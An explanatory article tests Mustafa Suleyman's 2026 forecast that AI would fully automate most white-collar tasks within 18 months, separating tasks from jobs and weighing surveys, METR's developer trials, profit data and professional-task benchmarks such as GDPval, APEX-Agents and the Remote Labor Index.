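# Mustafa Suleyman's 18-month white-collar automation forecast and the labor-market evidence of 2026

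## What Suleyman predicted and how it can be tested

White-collar workers work mostly at a desk with documents, numbers and messages, in fields such as law, accounting, project management, marketing, programming and administration. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, technology companies have sold AI for this work. Most of these products use large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code. The early products answered questions and drafted text. Newer ones work as agents that open files, run software and carry out assignments with many steps. Forecasts differ widely on how much office work such systems will take over and how soon.

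One of the shortest timelines came from Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's own models. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and joined Microsoft in 2024. In an interview published by the Financial Times on 11 February 2026, he told the paper's editor, Roula Khalaf, that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Counting from publication, the forecast falls due between 11 February and 11 August 2027.

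### The statement of February 2026

Suleyman made two claims. He first said he expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He then said of "white-collar work, where you're sitting down at a computer", whether as "a lawyer or an accountant or a project manager or a marketing person", that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI". His deadline was "within the next 12 to 18 months". The quotations come from The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, a news report on the interview. TechRadar's transcription from the video is almost identical.

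Suleyman gave two reasons, one of which was the exponential growth of computing power. In *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, Angelo (2026) reported for Fortune that he cited this growth and expected models to code better than most human programmers. He explained the argument more fully on 8 June in *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, an episode of The Verge's interview podcast Decoder. Over 15 years, he said, developers have applied about a trillion times more computation to essentially the same kind of model, and each tenfold increase has raised scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, by a fairly predictable amount. As a rough formula, a model's score is a + b·log₁₀(C), where C is the computation and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. This formula describes test scores and doesn't predict whether a law firm will let the model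 send anything to a client.

The podcast's host raised a different objection, that progress in coding may not carry over to law because a computer can check code by running it, whereas a judge doesn't validate a legal brief that way. Suleyman answered that good code also takes judgment to assess, and that chatbots had reached human level in conversation, where no automatic check exists. When the host asked how he measured that, he mentioned the millions of people who use chatbots for advice and support, and his own daily briefing, which he finds better than what his chief of staff can produce. Popularity and one executive's opinion of his briefing are weak evidence for a claim about most professions.

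His other reason was software engineering, where he thought the change was already visible. *Microsoft AI CEO*, Landymore's article for the magazine Futurism, quotes him as saying that many engineers use "AI-assisted coding for the vast majority of their code production". He said their role had shifted to debugging, scrutinizing and designing systems in the previous six months. This is an odd precedent for his forecast. "Fully automated" ought to mean that nobody has to do any of the task, but an engineer who debugs and scrutinizes what a model writes is still doing part of it.

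Microsoft gains if employers believe the forecast. It sells the AI assistant Copilot and has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. According to TechSpot, it also expects a large share of the business market for what Suleyman calls "professional-grade AGI", or AI that can do almost everything a human professional does.

### How "tasks" became "jobs"

The Financial Times kept Suleyman's word, "tasks". Its social media post of 12 February, which TechSpot reproduced, said that AI would fully automate "most of the tasks" that accountants, lawyers and other professionals do, but TechSpot's accompanying article said that AI would replace most white-collar *jobs*. Morales's article at Tom's Hardware ran under a headline about AI replacing every white-collar job, and Windows Central's headline was *Microsoft's head of AI says white‑collar jobs could vanish*. TechRadar transcribed Suleyman's sentence,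 then paraphrased it as a forecast about "job roles". Angelo's headline at Fortune avoided the word "jobs" but wrongly turned "most" tasks into "all white-collar work".

The forecast returned to the news in May. UTS (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary, mocked the revival and described the forecast as a countdown to the end of "our jobs".

### What he said in June

On Decoder, the host read Suleyman's February sentence back to him, said it implied that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people would have no jobs a year later, and asked whether that was still his timeline.

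"I said tasks," Suleyman replied. "So that does not mean jobs." He said labor economists divide a role into components, such as sending an email, talking to a colleague or putting together a PowerPoint. He said AI would take over more and more of these and people would work faster, but the role would not necessarily go away. The host objected that the February sentence did not distinguish tasks from sub-tasks. Suleyman repeated that tasks are the work people do to get the overall job done, and said the point was maybe "too nuanced even for the Financial Times".

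Suleyman is right that he said tasks, not jobs, and the Financial Times reported tasks. According to TechSpot's account of the February interview, he also said that AI agents that run the workflows of large organizations were two or three years away, mostly beyond the 18-month window. That would be strange if he had meant that office jobs would be gone by August 2027. The host's paraphrase, that most lawyers would have their jobs fully automated, goes further than the quotation.

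The rest of his answer fits the original much less well. In February he spoke of "most, if not all, professional tasks", but in June he spoke of "narrow administrative menial tasks", with creative work and judgment left to people. Much of a lawyer's professional work is judgment, so this is a much smaller claim. And if people are doing work "faster and more efficiently", AI has not fully automated it. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* set the two statements side by side, and Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, counted him among several AI executives who had reversed themselves. "Backtracks" seems a fair description of how he narrowed the range of tasks, but not of his position on jobs, which he hadn't mentioned in February.

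He was even vaguer about the date. The host asked twice whether the timeline held, and Suleyman neither repeated nor withdrew his forecast of 12 to 18 months. He said that, in the longer run, one could quibble over whether it would take a few years, a decade or 20 years to automate more and more "tasks, jobs, roles". But when the host asked whether political pushback had changed how he talked about AI, he answered that his beliefs had not changed in the past six months, a period that includes his February forecast. By his own account, then, the forecast stands, and it is fair to hold him to its original wording.

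The host had some grounds to suspect politics. Two weeks after the podcast, *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (Revell, 2026) reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had warned that AI companies must earn "social permission" and that the public won't tolerate talk of eliminating jobs. By then, Microsoft had a reason to prefer the milder version, whatever Suleyman meant in February.

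Commentators kept quoting Suleyman's February sentence after he had explained it. On 30 September the Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor called it "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful" in a column that also ran in The Straits Times as *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026). She complained that people who make such predictions underestimate what other people's jobs involve.

### Tasks, occupations and exposure

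An occupation is a category such as "accountant", a job is one person's paid position within it, and a task is one piece of the work, such as reconciling an account. The taxonomy that Suleyman appealed to exists. For the United States, the standard list is O*NET, a public database that the Department of Labor sponsors. It covers roughly 900 occupations and lists typically around 20 short task statements for each. Lawyers' tasks include interpreting laws for clients and representing them in court, and accountants' tasks include preparing and examining financial statements. O*NET also records how important each task is and how often people do it, based mostly on surveys of workers.

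Such a list is a simplification, because one task on it may take ten minutes a week and another two days. Suleyman did not say whether "most tasks" meant most of the items on the list or most of the hours worked, and the two can differ greatly.

Researchers use these lists to calculate *exposure*, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. In a simple version, they judge whether a current model could do each task or greatly speed it up, then take the share of tasks that qualify. An occupation with six such tasks out of ten scores 0.6. Other versions start from records of what people use AI for. Researchers can use high scores to decide where to look for an effect, but not to determine whether AI will replace workers or help them.

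That last distinction is between automation and augmentation. Suppose a client needs a new clause in a contract. Under full automation, AI drafts the clause and it goes into the contract without a lawyer's review. Under augmentation, a lawyer asks AI for a draft and then rewrites it, corrects one word, or only reads and approves it. The approval case is arguable, but it belongs with augmentation if "fully" is taken literally, because the checking is part of what the client pays for. Counting it as automation would make the forecast much easier to confirm.

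### Three readings of the forecast

People who argue about the forecast are often arguing about different claims, and there are at least these:

- **Reading A:** AI *can* perform most professional tasks at human level.
- **Reading B:** AI in fact *does* most of those tasks, and no person takes part.
- **Reading C:** the *jobs* disappear.

Suleyman's remark about human-level performance corresponds to reading A. His next sentence, which gives the deadline, corresponds to reading B on any ordinary understanding of "will be fully automated". The headlines added reading C.

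Reading A can be true for a long time while B is false, because somebody has to decide to hand the work over and pay for it. Nadella already comes close to asserting A. In *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, Constantin (2026) reported in December that Nadella considers AI capable enough for much office work and advises firms to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before they pick a model. A firm that asks that question may well decide to leave some tasks with people. A also doesn't lead directly to C. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes the prospect of AI improving itself seriously, but he argued in a July keynote, summarized in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

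The step from B to C is the one on which Suleyman's defense depends, and a made-up example shows how it can fail. Take a firm with ten accountants. Each works 40 hours a week on the same ten tasks, four hours on each. AI now takes over seven of the ten tasks completely, so reading B is true of this firm. Work that used to need 40 hours of an accountant's time needs 12. How many accountants the firm still needs depends on how much accounting it does:

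accountants needed = 10 × (1 − share of hours automated) × (new output ÷ old output)

| What happens | Is B true? | Accountants needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does seven tasks; the firm does the same amount of accounting | Yes | 3 |
| AI does seven tasks; the firm does twice as much accounting | Yes | 6 |
| AI does seven tasks; the firm does 3⅓ times as much accounting | Yes | 10 |
| AI does six tasks that were short, 12 hours in all; same amount of accounting | Yes, by number of tasks | 7 |
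| AI does no task alone but halves the time for every task; same amount of accounting | No | 5 |

In the third case, AI does most of the tasks and nobody loses a job, so B does not entail C. The firm could also keep all ten people without selling more if they spent the freed hours on better advice to clients or on work that nobody had time for before. Suleyman expects roughly this, with people trying more things because trying them has become easier.

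But the first case is just as consistent with B, and in that case seven of the ten jobs disappear. The distinction between tasks and jobs is correct, but much less comforting than he made it sound in June. If the accountants lost 70% of their hours, they would need more than three times as much work to keep everyone busy, and it is hard to see where that demand would come from in 18 months. So if B did come true on schedule, some of C would probably follow, perhaps after a delay. The title of Lorica's (2026) interview with Neil Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, gives the same order: *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*.

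In the last case, five accountants lose their jobs even though AI has not fully automated any task. Job losses would therefore not show that Suleyman was right about tasks.

### What would settle each reading

Because Suleyman gave a range, evidence could confirm his forecast as early as February 2027 but could not refute it until the window ends in August 2027.

**Reading A** can be tested by giving AI and experienced professionals the same assignment and files, then having experts grade the results without knowing who produced which. It would be confirmed if, in February or later, AI working alone did at least as well as the professionals on more than half of a representative set of tasks in each of the four professions. If the best models of August 2027 still do worse than lawyers on most legal tasks, Reading A is false for law, however well the models do in marketing. A representative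 set is hard to build because test designers prefer self-contained tasks with gradable answers, and O*NET lists many tasks that aren't like that, such as appearing in court. Time horizons help show how long a task a model can manage, but the usual figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and clients wouldn't accept that success rate from an accountant.

**Reading B** is the hardest to measure, because official labor statistics count people, hours and pay. They don't count tasks. The direct method would be to sample finished work in many firms and record whether a person had any hand in it. More than half untouched by people, across the four professions, would confirm B. Less than half in August 2027 would refute it. Without such a study the evidence has to be indirect, and some of it works in only one direction:

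- The adoption rate sets a ceiling. A firm that doesn't use AI has automated nothing with it. If firms with 40% of all white-collar work use AI, then AI can't be doing more than 40% of that work, even if those firms have handed over everything. Adoption below half in August 2027 would thus sink reading B. Adoption above half would prove little, since a firm with one chatbot subscription also counts as a user.
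- AI companies' usage records can separate people who hand over a whole task from people who go back and forth with the model. They come from sellers of AI, though, and they leave out all the work that never reaches an AI system, so they can't give a share of the total.
- Labor productivity, output per hour worked, offers a cross-check. If AI did half of a profession's work, by hours, and output stayed the same, output per remaining hour would double. In the accounting firm, with 70% of hours gone, it would more than triple. People might waste some of the time they save, but jumps of that size would be hard to miss.

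**Reading C** has the best data, mainly from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Census Bureau conducts every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The government uses it to calculate the unemployment rate. Interviewers contact about 60,000 households and ask who worked in a particular week, what work they did, and for how long. Anyone who did at least an hour of paid work counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person without a job must be available for work and, with few exceptions, have looked for it in the past four weeks. A dismissed accountant who takes a job in a café therefore counts as employed, and one who gives up looking drops out of the unemployment rate. The number of people still working as accountants is a better test of reading C than the unemployment rate. Counts for a single occupation are noisy, though. An occupation with 1% of all workers supplies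 only a few hundred respondents a month, so small monthly changes mean very little.

The headlines' version of C, that most jobs in the four professions will disappear, can be tested with almost no statistical analysis. Employment in those professions would have to fall by more than half, and the drop would show in the figures for February or August 2027, which come out about a month later. Employment close to its early 2026 level in August 2027 would refute that version.

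A milder version, in which AI removes a few percent of the jobs, is much harder to judge, because employment also moves with interest rates, government budgets and the business cycle. Economists often turn to *difference-in-differences* here. They compare the change in a group that AI affects with the change over the same period in a similar group that it doesn't:

estimated effect = (change in exposed occupations) − (change in unexposed occupations)

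If employment in exposed occupations falls from 100 to 95 while employment in unexposed ones falls from 100 to 98, the method attributes 3 points of the 5-point loss to AI, because the unexposed group lost 2 points without it. This is right only if both groups would have moved in parallel had AI not arrived. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to without AI. If software firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then shrank, programmers would have lost jobs anyway, and the method would wrongly attribute those losses to AI. The estimate also counts the same person twice when a dismissed accountant takes a job in an unexposed occupation, because employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group.

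## What the May 2026 coverage set against the forecast

On 16 May 2026, three months after the Financial Times interview, Fortune republished its February article about Suleyman. The headline and nearly all of the text were the same, but the article now ended with a harsh verdict on him. Although it contained no new forecast, other coverage followed. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry dated 16 May, *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs*, lists the forecast as a hazard. The entry's summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, again changes Suleyman's tasks to "roles". On 22 May Michael Davis, a research fellow in law at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote in the UTS commentary that the forecast was "getting another run" in the business and tech media "for some reason", probably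 because Fortune had republished its article.

### Fortune's two versions

In both versions Angelo set three sources against the forecast: a Thomson Reuters report on professional firms, a trial of software developers by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and profit figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. The main differences are these:

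| Passage | 13 February | 16 May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence from Thomson Reuters, METR and Slok | Three paragraphs | The same three paragraphs, word for word |
| Heading above that evidence | "The current reality of AI and white-collar work" | "AI's real impact on professional jobs: mixed results so far" |
| Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs | No comment | A note that he "recently changed his tune" |
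| Job cuts attributed to AI | About 55,000 in 2025 | 49,135 so far in 2026 |
| Verdict on the forecast | None | The past three months "haven't aged his take well"; AI is "kind of a bust" |

The verdict is about February to May, but Angelo's three pieces of evidence were already in the February version, so they can't show what happened afterwards. The May text was only lightly revised and still calls a February essay "the viral essay of the week".

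Fortune updated only one statistic, the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas's count of job cuts, and it suggests more disruption. Below the text, Fortune also linked to newer articles, one about automation layoffs that weren't generating returns and another about workers who refuse to use AI. Perhaps these are the "mounting evidence" behind the verdict, but Angelo doesn't discuss them. The sentence that calls AI a bust also mentions Anthropic's lead in enterprise revenue, the money that businesses pay for AI.

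### The Thomson Reuters survey

Thomson Reuters publishes legal and tax information and sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants. On 15 April 2025, ten months before the forecast, Thomson Reuters (2025) released its *2025 Generative AI in Professional Services Report*, based on a survey of people in law, tax, accounting, corporate risk and government. According to The Global Legal Post's *Number of legal professionals using Gen AI jumps sharply over past year*, the survey had 1,702 respondents, of whom 42% were in the United States and 30% worked at law firms.

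The survey, which asked about use and attitudes, found that organizations' use of generative AI rose from 12% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, Tech Monitor reported. WICPA's *Generative AI usage rises in accounting industry* (2025), a notice from an accountants' association, reported a rise from 8% to 21% among tax, audit and accounting firms. LawSites (2025) reported that lawyers mentioned document review most often (77%), followed by legal research and document summarization (74% each). It also quoted the survey report's conclusion that generative AI "has not broken the ways professionals work".

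So Angelo was right that these professions were still experimenting. He also wrote that the results showed "marginal productivity improvements", but a questionnaire can only record whether people think they have become more productive.

The survey bears on reading B, that AI in fact does most of the tasks unaided, because adoption limits the share of tasks AI can do. In early 2025, 22% of these organizations used generative AI. That isn't a strict upper limit on AI's share of tasks, because staff may use chatbots on their own accounts and the survey counted answers, not hours of work, but it is far below half. Thomson Reuters isn't an independent source, since it sells AI to lawyers, but it would presumably like to report high adoption, so there's little reason to distrust a low figure.

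Fortune's figure came from an older edition. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) was available by February 2026 and showed that the share had reached 40%. This was still below half, so Fortune could have made the same argument with the current figure.

The coverage also left out that 79% of tax firms in the 2025 survey expected significant integration of generative AI by 2027. Integration is much weaker than full automation, but firms that expected it did not consider AI a failure.

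### METR's trial of software developers

METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), was much better designed for measuring productivity. METR neither develops nor sells AI, so its evidence is independent. It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and paid them $150 an hour. Most had over a decade of experience, and on average they had spent five years on their project. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

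Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were already fixed, developers couldn't skew the results in AI's favor by using it for the easy ones or by splitting one task into three. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

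METR measured the percentage change in working time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The answer was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. (The raw averages differ by 34%, but the coin flips happened to give AI slightly harder tasks, and the 19% figure corrects for this.)

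The developers didn't notice. Before the study they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so they thought the one-hour task had taken 48 minutes. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

In screen recordings, developers allowed to use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the projects' size. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, because the 44% of developers who had used it before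 lost about as much time as the others.

Angelo correctly reported that the slowdown happened "in some instances", but it is easy to read too much into the result. Becker and colleagues wrote that it didn't show that AI is useless in other settings or that future models wouldn't speed up these same developers. In August 2025, METR (2025) called overgeneralization an obvious concern in publicizing the trial.

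A person worked on every task, with or without AI, so the trial measured augmentation. Its results don't show how many tasks AI can do alone, and a slowdown under augmentation doesn't rule out automation later. The paper's preliminary tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone are closer to reading A of the forecast, that AI can perform most professional tasks at human level. The model could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so its work was not yet at human level by these projects' standards.

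The trial does more to weaken Suleyman's argument from software engineers' heavy use of AI. The developers in METR's trial used AI and liked it, but it slowed them down, so heavy use and enthusiasm are poor evidence of a productivity gain. This conclusion has held up better than the 19% slowdown figure because it concerns how people judge their own speed rather than what a 2025 model could do.

### METR's second attempt

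METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) described the outcome on 24 February 2026, eleven days after the first version of Fortune's article and almost three months before the second. The second version still refers to the older study, which found a slowdown, as "a recent study".

This time 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now *reduced* the time taken by 18% for returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by 4% for new recruits, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so the estimates alone don't establish a speedup. METR still thought it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before,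 partly because of problems with the experiment.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join METR's study, and they were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the no-AI tasks they were assigned. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

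Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. AI would save two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving, even with a fair coin flip, because the coin flip covers only the six tasks submitted.

Task times were also hard to measure because some developers now ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, and couldn't say how many hours each had taken. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speedup, but only very weak evidence for its size.

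Self-reported gains are much larger. On 11 May, five days before Fortune's second version, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the *value* of their work, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap would make sense if people use AI to quickly build things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an elaborate dashboard for a small project.

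Neither set of answers deserves much trust, given how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

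METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which all participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so it didn't measure how either group would have done without AI. But Opus 4.6 was already in use in the spring of 2026, and a gain of this size over it makes a trial of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 a poor guide to current tools. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) gives METR's broader measurements of that progress.

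### Slok's profit margins

Angelo's third source was Slok's finding that Big Tech's profit margins had risen by more than 20% in the fourth quarter of 2025, while those of the broader Bloomberg 500 index had hardly changed. An index of the 500 largest US companies would normally include Big Tech, so the comparison as Angelo described it doesn't cleanly separate Big Tech from other companies.

He also quoted Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech*, a note from a few days earlier. In it, Slok compared analysts' earnings expectations for the "Magnificent Seven", a group of giant technology companies that includes Microsoft, with those for the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Since the US tariff announcement of April 2025, expectations had risen a lot for the seven and barely moved for the rest. The comparison covers only expectations, and Slok did not try to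 isolate AI's effect on them.

The day after Fortune's first version appeared, Slok wrote that AI was not yet visible in data on employment, productivity or inflation either, as Fortune (2026) reported. Those data are more relevant to the forecast than profits, but the May article doesn't mention them.

Profit margins don't directly test any of the three readings. A firm with revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million has a margin of 10%. If AI takes over work that used to cost $5 million in wages and the AI company charges $5 million for it, the margin stays at 10%. If the AI is nearly free but competition forces the firm to pass the $5 million in savings on to clients, revenue falls to $95 million, costs fall to $85 million, and the margin is 10.5%. In both cases AI has automated a good deal of work, but an investor looking at the margin would see almost no change. High margins at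 Big Tech aren't conclusive either, because some of those companies earn money by selling AI and computing power whether or not their customers get much out of it.

Unlike the METR result, Slok's observation was still current in May, and it held up afterwards. On 9 August, Slok (2026) wrote in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that the other 493 companies were spending heavily on AI without any effect on their margins. But three days later, Slok (2026) argued that earnings expectations implied remarkably little disruption from AI and that markets might be underestimating it. If they are, the expectations Fortune quoted are weak evidence against Suleyman's forecast.

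### Whether the verdict was justified

Doubt about the forecast was reasonable in May, because the professions Suleyman named had started from very low adoption and he expected most of their tasks to be automated within 18 months. The Thomson Reuters survey supported that doubt, though it was out of date. METR's trial was sound but also old, and Fortune should not have presented the slowdown without the follow-up, which was already public in February. Slok's figures were recent enough, but they measured whether companies outside tech profit from AI, which is a different question. None of this justified "kind of a bust" or the claim that the forecast had aged badly since February.

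Skeptics had better evidence available. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton 2026), a Harvard study first released in January and revised in August, used records of coding, task tracking and meetings from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison between early and late adopters. AI raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry over to the firms' software output or to employment. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues check a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These findings bear on reading B much more directly than a profit margin does, because work that people must review isn't fully automated. Skeptics could also cite them without claiming that AI still makes programmers slower.

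Davis, in the UTS commentary, offered no data but criticized Suleyman's wording. He wrote that the tasks Suleyman seemed to have in mind were "pretty prosaic", such as filling in spreadsheets and looking things up. In medicine, Suleyman expected AI to make accurate diagnoses from patients' records and leave doctors to concentrate on patient care. Davis objected that patient care is a doctor's most fundamental professional task. That is a good argument against "most, if not all, professional tasks", and Suleyman more or less conceded the point in June when he spoke of menial administrative work. Davis is less convincing when he asks whether a system that produces "statistically probable answers" is even intelligent, because an employer who wants a spreadsheet filled in doesn't need to know that.

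## Whether AI can complete professional tasks

Reading A of the forecast is that AI can perform most professional tasks at human level. Several groups have tried to measure this, and their early results differ widely. In the autumn of 2025, the best model in one test did at least as well as professionals on almost half of the tasks, while the best agent in another successfully completed one project in forty. Both results are believable because the tests used very different tasks.

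### Assignments that come with everything needed

The test with the high score is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations, including lawyers and accountants, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own real work into assignments, each with a brief, any files that go with it, and a finished piece of work by a professional. A model produces its own version from the same brief and files. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the two versions without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

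Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score in the first results, 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that the best models were approaching the experts in quality and improving roughly linearly. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for its own GPT-5.4, which several newer models have since overtaken.

OpenAI sells AI, so this is not independent evidence, although it reported that a competitor's model came first in its own test and published 220 of the tasks for others to check. The bigger problem is that a win rate counts every loss the same, however serious the error. If a model loses 17% of comparisons, some of those losses may be due to a slightly clumsy slide and others to a wrong number in a valuation. OpenAI's estimates of the time and money that AI could save also assumed that a person would oversee the model, so they apply to augmentation rather than automation.

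The research group MIT FutureTech covered many more kinds of work with a lighter test. It doesn't sell AI, but its funders were the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and a technology company that it doesn't name. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, started from the O*NET task list and used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. For 6,648 of these they collected one or two concrete cases, with all the necessary information in the text. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each case, in 700 words at most. People with experience of the job then rated every answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it:

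| Rating | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Not useful; much or all of it needs redoing |
| 4–6 | Useful after a person edits it |
| 7 | Usable as delivered, at the minimum standard |
| 8 | Usable as delivered, as good as an average worker's |
| 9 | Usable as delivered, better than an average worker's |

A score of 7 comes close to what full automation requires because the answer needs no edits, although a person still had to read it to give it that score. Across all 41 models, including small and old ones, 60% of answers scored at least a 7, 49.7% at least an 8, and 27% a 9. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models went from roughly 60% usable answers in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025, when the data end. The study includes no models released in 2026.

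Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, it would fall from 30% in mid-2025 to around 17% in August 2027, when Suleyman's forecast period ends. Mertens and colleagues themselves project that the best models will produce usable answers 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They call this a fast scenario because it assumes that progress doesn't slow.

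The results also differ somewhat by field. The share of usable answers was 63.9% in office and administrative work and 55.6% in business and financial operations, which includes accountants. Legal work had the lowest share, 49.8%, based on only 600 ratings.

These percentages cover only tasks that GPT-4 had classified as suitable for a language model, so they overstate how much of a whole profession's work AI can do. If 70% of a profession's tasks pass that screening and a model succeeds on 70% of those, it can do 49% of all the profession's tasks, just short of "most", despite scoring 70% in the study.

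### Assignments spread across files, and whole projects

Office workers rarely get everything a task requires in one message. A junior banker has to find the right version of the spreadsheet, notice that a colleague changed an assumption in an email, and put the answer in the right document. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these conditions in *APEX-Agents*. They work at Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data and tests for AI developers. Mercor therefore earns its money from the AI industry, though it doesn't sell a rival model.

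Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the 480 tasks. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study that reused them, describes 33 simulated workplaces, each with shared files and office software. An agent might have to review a contract, value a company in a spreadsheet or reconcile the results of a survey. Most tasks require a written answer, and the rest require a new or edited document. An automated judge checks the answer and any changed files against a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if its work meets every one.

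In January 2026 the best agent, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks at the first attempt. Google reported 33.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro the following month. These scores are low partly because the tasks carry no partial credit. If a task has five criteria and an agent meets each of them 75% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of such tasks, though a supervisor might reasonably call its work three-quarters right. The scoring is therefore a harsh test of usefulness, but it is a sensible test of full automation, because a lawyer can't send out a contract review that misses one of five problems.

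The lowest scores came from whole freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and their colleagues worked mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. The agents received each client's brief and input files. Human evaluators then compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent, from the startup Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

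People still quote that figure, but it predates every model released this year and shouldn't be used to describe the agents of late 2026. The projects also lean towards video, animation, product design and architecture, where an agent has to produce a working 3D model or an edited film, so even an up-to-date score would be weak evidence about accountants. The standard still applies, though. A client pays for a finished project, and if an agent completes nine-tenths of one, a freelancer still has to understand it and do the rest.

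### How long a task AI can manage

METR, the nonprofit that ran the developer trial, also measures how AI performance falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same task several times, and METR records whether it passed or failed. METR fits a curve of success against task length across all the tasks. The model's time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the model runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

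*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour. The horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly faster towards the end. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. If that pace of doubling continued, the best horizon in August 2027 would be around 145 hours, or more than three working weeks.

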